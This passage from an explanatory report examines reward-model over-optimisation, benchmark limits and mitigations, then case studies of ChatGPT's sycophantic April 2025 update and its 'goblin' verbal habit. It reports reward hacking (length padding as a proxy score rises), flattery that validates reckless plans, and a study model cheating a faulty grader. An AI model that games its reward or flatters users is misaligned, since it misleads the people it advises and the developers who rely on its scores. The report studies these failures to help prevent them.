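where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M, so each doubling of the data would justify about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. A smaller budget would waste what the data can teach, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

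The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the peak gold reward on 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the sharply diminishing return on extra data, although the square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They approximated the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting stored answers, rather than using it to train policies.

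In ordinary training runs, the curve is harder to see because there is no gold score to plot. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* says that the training reward usually keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its precise shape.

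Sometimes the true reward does not rise at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for a legal reasoning model in which the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. A check on a few hundred answers, or even a chart of their length, would have shown early that something was wrong.

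### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

The shop may prefer to download a reward model that someone else has trained. Benchmarks rank these models mostly by accuracy, the share of test questions on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. This takes much less computation than training a chatbot with each candidate, but the ranking is only useful if it predicts how well those chatbots would perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that RewardBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks, predicted this badly. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

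Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 questions, about 70% of them unpublished and from real users. Most questions require the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two versions agreed less for models from other developers than for models the team had trained itself, and the team suspects that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

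The team then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from the same chatbot, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the results. But choosing among 16 answers is mild optimisation. The formula for best-of-n sampling shows that it moves the policy a distance of only 1.35, which is still on the rising part of the curve in the example above.

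The benchmark was much less useful with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Its average before this training was 54.1. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all brought the chatbot to about 60, so a higher benchmark score within that range made almost no difference. Some top-scoring reward models did considerably worse. They had started from a different version of Llama than the chatbot had, or had learned from comparisons on a different mix of questions. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and train their own from the model they want to improve, which costs more than downloading one. They reported only the best checkpoint of each run, so the experiment can't show which reward models would have lasted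 longest under further optimisation.

Other benchmarks have the same difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with the ranking after best-of-n sampling and at 0.37 with the ranking after PPO. Both correlations are weak, but two other benchmarks in the comparison were below 0.15 on both.

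*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error's effect depends on how often the policy gives the answers concerned. In the paper's simplest case, the push that training gives an answer equals the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the average reward is 0. A mediocre answer with a reward of 0.3 and a probability of 50% gets a push of 0.15, while an excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.01. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would help the policy find the excellent one.

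By the same reasoning, errors about very rare answers are harmless, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, which is consistent with problems appearing late in a run. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted results after training better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

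A reward model can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting them in quotation marks. All ten leading reward models it tested lost accuracy. In the mathematics questions, the right solution always gave its result in a box and the wrong one always under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original benchmark may have ranked the models in the wrong order.

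Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an added penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. On difficult chat questions, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points after the alterations, compared with 16.6 for a standard model. But it was less accurate on the unaltered questions, getting 66.4% right compared with the standard model's 70.6%. When each reward model picked from 64 answers or supplied training examples, the more robust one led to the better answer in up to 59% of cases. The LLM that judged which answers were better had also written the paraphrases.

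### Penalties, ensembles and retraining

The usual protection during training is a KL penalty. The policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

so that an answer which has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β from its score. This discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty did no more for the true reward than stopping early. At any given distance, the policy had the same gold score with or without it, and a higher proxy score with it. The researchers warn that this could depend heavily on their settings. A penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but the developer still has to find out where the peak is.

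An ensemble uses several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models give a padded answer scores of 3, 2.8 and 0.5. The average is 2.1, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score, 0.5, so that padding is no longer rewarded. If all three models had learned to prefer long answers from the same comparisons, they might score it 3, 2.8 and 2.7, and even the lowest score would encourage padding. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also take more computation, because each model has to score every answer in training.

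Retraining deals with the shift more directly. The developer stops, collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues. If a and b stay the same in every round and distances add across rounds, splitting a reinforcement-learning run of length d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. Another increase of the same size would require four rounds in total.

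Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. The proxy reward models became more robust and over-optimisation generally decreased, but for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

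Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, though training then takes more computation with every round. Restarting the policy from its original weights was the safest choice, because a policy that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. But restarting discards earlier training and limits how far the policy can improve. In a real project, people would also have to label new comparisons every round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continuously from the policy's internal states instead. This lets the reward model adapt as the policy changes, but those states don't provide new human judgements of the answers' quality.

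### What the gold model leaves out

The curves for best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and repeated retraining all come from experiments that treat a gold model's score as the truth. Human labels can be wrong, because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and his colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A proxy that predicted those human verdicts perfectly would still have trained the wrong behaviour. An experiment with a gold model can't detect this failure, because it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels.

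The gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes. In the OpenAI experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both overrated long answers, padding would raise both scores, and the gold score would keep rising after people had begun to find the answers worse. The researchers also did not expect their policies to be able to deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they advise caution in applying the formulas to more capable systems. A developer who wants to know where the peak lies for real users therefore has to ask people to compare answers from several points in the run, an expense the researchers avoided by using the gold model.

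## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI human feedback at almost no expense. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on these ratings. The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear even when this was untrue or bad for them.

The update was to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. A system prompt is easy to change, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that it affects a model's answers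 less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawn version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This mattered more than it would have a year earlier because many more people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted it had not made a primary focus.

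### How the reward signals added up

To update a model, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. OpenAI chooses the signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The updated model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

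OpenAI has not published its weights or the formula that combines the signals. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

total reward = w_primary × primary score + w_thumbs × thumbs score

A user might ask for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer would point out the flaw, and a flattering one would praise the plan. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

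| | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The candid answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary signal and 0.2 lower on thumbs, so it gets the higher total as long as thumbs weigh less than the primary signal. When thumbs weigh more, training makes the flattering answer more likely. The gap between the scores matters as much as the weights. If the thumbs scores were 0.4 and 0.8, the flattering answer would win once thumbs had more than half the weight of the primary signal.

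The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and favours the candid answer by 0.2, while two new signals each have a weight of 0.6 and favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The candid answer still leads by 0.08 when either new signal is added alone, but trails by 0.04 when both are added, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have approved both. This is only a rough picture of the April update, since not all of its changes were reward signals. OpenAI's account includes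 no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) guesses that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from single answers rather than pairs, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He finds it obvious that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

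Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiment, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs data. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in the answer they rate, unlike a paid labeller judging a stranger's plan.

A further weakness is that users can press thumbs-up as soon as an answer appears, long before they find out whether the advice was any good. A thumbs-up for praise of a business idea stays in the training data even if the business fails a year later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

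### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI tested the new model offline on stored questions about mathematics and coding, and on its chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A user who wants praise for a bad plan fits neither category. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

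OpenAI then ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But thumbs ratings had also been part of the training reward, so the test partly repeated the training objective. If the model had learned that flattery leads to thumbs-up ratings, the same flattery would have improved its test result. Side-by-side preferences also came from users and could have had the same bias. Judges who had not written the prompts would have given OpenAI a more independent check.

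OpenAI also asks experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well to spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy itself. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet turned their work into release tests. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before OpenAI had a metric for it.

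### Whether to overrule the testers

The model's metrics were good, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it were positive, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time. The testers' complaint was vague, and Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways nobody can pin down. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and these looked strong apart from the testers' reports. A handful of experts are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. Lambert even suggests that the new version may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and may have failed only at personal reflection and debate.

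But OpenAI describes these hands-on sessions as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. If good results on those tests are enough to overrule the testers, the testers can never stop a release for the kind of problem they are there to find. The number of favourable signals also counts for little here, because none of them measured sycophancy and good results on coding and mathematics are not evidence about it.

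A better decision would have needed the testers' track record, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so their unease would be justified about 17% of the time. A company that held back every such update would usually be delaying a sound one, but the policy would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than about six times as much harm as a delay. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the harm may well have been that large.

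OpenAI could also have responded to the testers' unease with a stress test, rather than blocking the release or ignoring them. It could have given the old and new models a few dozen conversations in which a user describes a reckless plan or asks for praise. Comparing the two sets of answers would have taken little time relative to training the model, and it might have identified a specific fault behind the testers' vague impression.

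### What OpenAI promised and what it measured

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed itself to blocking on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight
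- let some users try new models in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

In its first statement it had also promised to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would weigh heavily.

The GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model that August, included a sycophancy score. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, so it does not show how the withdrawn version would have scored.

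OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This counteracts signals that favour flattery, but makes the new metric a training target. OpenAI does not specify whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test results. If so, part of the improvement could come from flattery that the grader misses. The A/B tests used live conversations, so they help detect a model that does well only on the fixed set, but they don't help detect flattery that the grader misses.

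Later system cards contain less about sycophancy. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant give no score for it, and those for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 have no section on it. They do report emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A language model checks the answers against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share that comply. This differs from measuring sycophancy, since a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on the chatbot.

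OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the emotional-reliance test in October. By November, the test was part of the pre-release safety review, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). At that time, it used fixed conversations and graded only the model's last answer. For its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes, and it now grades every answer. It used simulated users again in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026).

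| Source | Test | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.976 |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.952 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.992 |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.995 | GPT-5.5 Instant: 0.963 |
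| OpenAI, August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |

The jump in the first row probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any successor would look better on such a test.

Scores from different cards are also hard to compare. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 in October and 0.688 in November, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 in March and 0.976 in May. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally compare only scores within the same table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

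Three of the five new models scored lower than their predecessors, and OpenAI released them all. It described the drop for GPT-5.5 Instant as not statistically significant and GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable to the model before it. In both cases it added that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers. As in April 2025, the results from live users were more reassuring than those from elsewhere, but OpenAI was now counting bad answers as well as measuring whether users approved. For GPT-5.1 Instant, early online measurements also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI promised to investigate further, but its card gives no score at which it would have withheld the model.

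Small A/B tests are a weak check on such rare behaviour. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, then graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 16 in 100,000 answers from the old model broke the emotional-reliance policy, compared with about 10 from the new one. At the older rate, an A/B test with 10,000 answers would contain one or two violations, too few to reveal a doubling.

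Rewriting stored conversations gives OpenAI a much larger sample before release. But the old model wrote all the earlier answers, so the method cannot show where the new model would have led the conversation. Simulated users can show this, although they may not behave like real ones.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health measures only check whether an answer violates policy, when what matters most is whether it helps or harms the user. An answer can follow every rule and still make someone more confident in a bad decision.

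### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers outside OpenAI do not agree on what a sycophancy test should count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks that define sycophancy differently. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. Another measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how much a model protects the user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), ELEPHANT checks for answers that validate the user's feelings and views, avoid clear guidance or accept the user's framing uncritically.

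A model can do well by one definition of sycophancy and badly by another. It may keep saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia when a user insists it is Sydney, then tell the same user that resigning in a rage was brave. The faults OpenAI described in the April update were mostly of the second kind, so the update could have passed a release test based on factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes its measure only as a score for the level of sycophancy, and outsiders cannot tell from this what the measure counts.

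Each definition can also penalise good answers. A model that agrees with a user's political opinion may have reached the same view for good reasons, and a gentle, indirect answer may be right for somebody in mourning. The pushback benchmark avoids one such mistake by separately counting cases where a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Training a chatbot against every change of answer would make it keep its wrong answers even when users correct them.

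Comparing a model with people gives some idea of how much validation is too much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships. They found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Without such a human baseline, it is hard to know whether GPT-5's score of 0.052 is low enough.

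*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from human judgement instead, using a questionnaire of eight items that raters score from 1 to 5 after reading a whole conversation. It then uses 838 conversations between people and chatbots to test whether language models could take over the rating. Automated rating would make the scale cheap enough for routine use, but the result would depend on the quality of another LLM judge.

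The wording of test questions also matters. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) kept each user's situation the same and varied how the user described it. Models often became more sycophantic when the user sought validation or applied emotional pressure, and less so when the prompt included a counter-argument or asked them not to flatter. A test with only neutrally worded questions could therefore underestimate how much a model flatters users who seek reassurance.

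## Tracing the "goblin" habit to one reward signal

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because the fault was so obvious. A subtler fault can last much longer. In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and it took several months to find out why. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one phrase that users reported, "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

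OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the "goblin" habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The habit had not shown up as a drop in any evaluation score or a jump in any training metric. A single mention of a "little goblin" could even be charming, and the habit became hard to miss only as it grew from model to model.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had happened to come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. In this first count, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the 175% rise could mean going from 4 mentions per million answers to 11, or from 4 per thousand to 11.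 OpenAI says that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

A raw count also includes answers where goblins are relevant. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of answers that contain a phrase and the share in which it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 30 of 1,000 answers mention goblins and 24 of those are about fantasy games, the shares are 3% and 0.6%. The second share is a better measure of what annoys users, but someone has to read the answers to calculate it. Longer answers are also more likely to mention goblins, so a count should allow for length.

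### One personality with most of the goblins

OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that the words were especially common among users who chose the "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt called the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions.

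Suppose 100,000 answers contain 300 mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy answers then have 200 of them, or 80 per thousand answers, and the other 97,500 have 100, or about 1 per thousand. The ratio is the same whatever the total:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as elsewhere. The precision of this estimate depends on how many mentions OpenAI counted, which its text does not give. With only 300 mentions, a 95% interval would run from about 62 to 100.

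OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that the models were not simply following an internet trend, which should have affected all personalities more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that training caused the habit. A prompt that asks for playfulness may lead any model to mention goblins more often, and people who choose "Nerdy" may ask more questions about fantasy games. Neither possibility explains why goblins became more common with new models, unless the prompt or the users changed too. OpenAI therefore examined the training.

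### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. It has not published the exact calculation, but a simple version has four steps:

1. Find a task with some answers that contain the words and some that don't.
2. Subtract the average reward of the answers without the words from the average reward of those with them.
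3. Average this difference, the uplift, over all such tasks in a dataset.
4. Repeat for every dataset and every reward signal.

Suppose the model writes eight explanations of what a browser's cache does. Two mention goblins and score 0.74 and 0.70, an average of 0.72. The other six average 0.62, so the uplift for this task is 0.10.

The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

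An audit that ignored the task could easily blame an innocent signal. In this invented example, the word makes no difference to the score on either task:

| Task | Answers with "goblin" | Their average reward | Answers without | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a fantasy game | 80 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Explain a tax return | 5 | 0.40 | 95 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 85 | 0.78 | 115 | 0.47 |

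The last row shows an apparent bonus of 0.31 for goblins. It arises only because answers in fantasy games tend both to mention goblins and to score high for playfulness. Comparing answers within each task removes it.

Even among answers to the same task, one that mentions a goblin may also be longer or contain more jokes, and the grader may be rewarding those features instead. Training spreads the goblins either way, but the right fix depends on what the grader rewards. If it rewards playful metaphors in general, penalising "goblin" may lead the model to mention raccoons instead. OpenAI could test whether the word itself raises the score by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance", leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again. OpenAI's text doesn't describe such a test.

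The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure the size of the uplift, and its strength as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that fits is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the signal neither favored nor penalized mentions of goblins and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would show a positive uplift about 1.3% of the time. Someone who checked 20 such signals would find at least one result like this nearly a quarter of the time. OpenAI's finding is more credible than a result from that kind of search, because usage data had already linked goblins to Nerdy before the audit.

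### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared without the prompt. It tracked the mention rate during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.5 to 1 per thousand without it. Most users would still rarely see a goblin, but because there are 39 times as many answers without the prompt, those answers would contain about a third of the extra mentions.

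The same weights produce the answers in both cases, so adjusting them to make goblins more likely under one prompt can also make goblins more likely under others. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" this transfer, and is right to be cautious because something else in the training could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but OpenAI does not mention one.

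Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one system prompt, and then tested them with that prompt and with others. When they trained the larger model with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with others. When they trained with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, goblins appeared mostly with that prompt, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points.

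A nerdy prompt therefore does not make a habit spread by itself. The model's earlier training also matters, as another of their experiments shows:

| Goblin training | Mentions with the specific prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

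Much of the 68.0% was already present after the first stage, but the second stage added about 22 points under prompts it never used. The same training on a fresh model had almost no effect under those prompts. If OpenAI's models already had a slight goblin habit in ordinary conversation, the effects of Nerdy training could have spread more easily. The comparison is loose because these small models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI traces its habit to reinforcement learning.

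Zhao and colleagues also found that a different fault, cheating, spread from one prompt to others under reinforcement learning. A model they trained with a programmer's prompt learned to cheat a faulty grader in 49.8% of its answers. Under three other prompts, it cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, and the prompt that explicitly forbade cheating made no difference.

Habits can also spread between topics. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when researchers fine-tune all of a model's weights to give it a persona, the rate at which the persona appears outside the training topics is often consistently related to the rate within them. If the same were true of prompts, developers could estimate, before a habit reached users, how far it would spread.

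OpenAI describes a second way the habit can spread, through the reuse of model outputs in training. Some answers generated during reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If playful answers earn high rewards and some contain goblins, goblins become more common in the outputs, then in the fine-tuning examples, and then in the next model's answers.

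Reusing a model's answers as training examples would only preserve the habit. If 1% of answers mention goblins and a developer picks examples at random, about 1% of the examples will mention them too. The share grows only if goblin answers are more likely to be picked than others. If they are twice as likely, and each new model reproduces the share in its examples, the share rises to 2% after one round, 3.9% after two and 7.5% after three. The examples also remain in the data after the developer removes the original reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

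### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It had identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that looks only for words would also remove useful answers about birds, such as those that mention pigeons.

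GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when Nerdy was left out of the comparison. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The ban appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

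The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the instruction a workaround. The instruction leaves the habit in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the ban. Instructions may also only partly suppress a trained habit. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, telling it to refuse them reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, still above the original model's 0%.

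*the goblins are the paperclips*, a critical essay from May 2026, describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". This is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the data, which were meant to fix later models. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people noticed this habit because it was a single noun that anyone could search for. A misplaced reward might also change how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds, and the essay's guess is that less visible effects like these are much more common.

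Comparing rewards within each task would work for any feature that software can detect, such as length or the number of headings, but someone first has to think of the feature. A developer could instead test every word in the vocabulary, but at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 of every 10,000 harmless words would look suspicious by chance.

Zhao and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not require knowing the habit in advance. During training, a penalty discourages the model from changing its answers when it has no system prompt. In their goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger one. Mentions under the training prompt did not fall. Because the penalty preserves the model's earlier behavior, a model that already mentioned goblins too often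 would keep doing so.

OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems at their root. It does not describe the tools or report anything else it has found with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would detect a habit that nobody had complained about. It is also unclear how well the repair worked on the models that OpenAI trained afterwards. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. OpenAI's September note on the writing style of GPT-6 Sol and Luna shows selected examples side by side, without an overall rate of tics.

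## Claude's quality regressions that the evaluations missed

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins once someone thought to look for them. Users' complaints about Anthropic's language model, Claude, were vaguer. Twice, they said that it had got worse, and the company's evaluations did not at first show a problem. Both times, Anthropic eventually found three separate causes and published an engineering postmortem explaining what had gone wrong.

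### Three bugs in 2025

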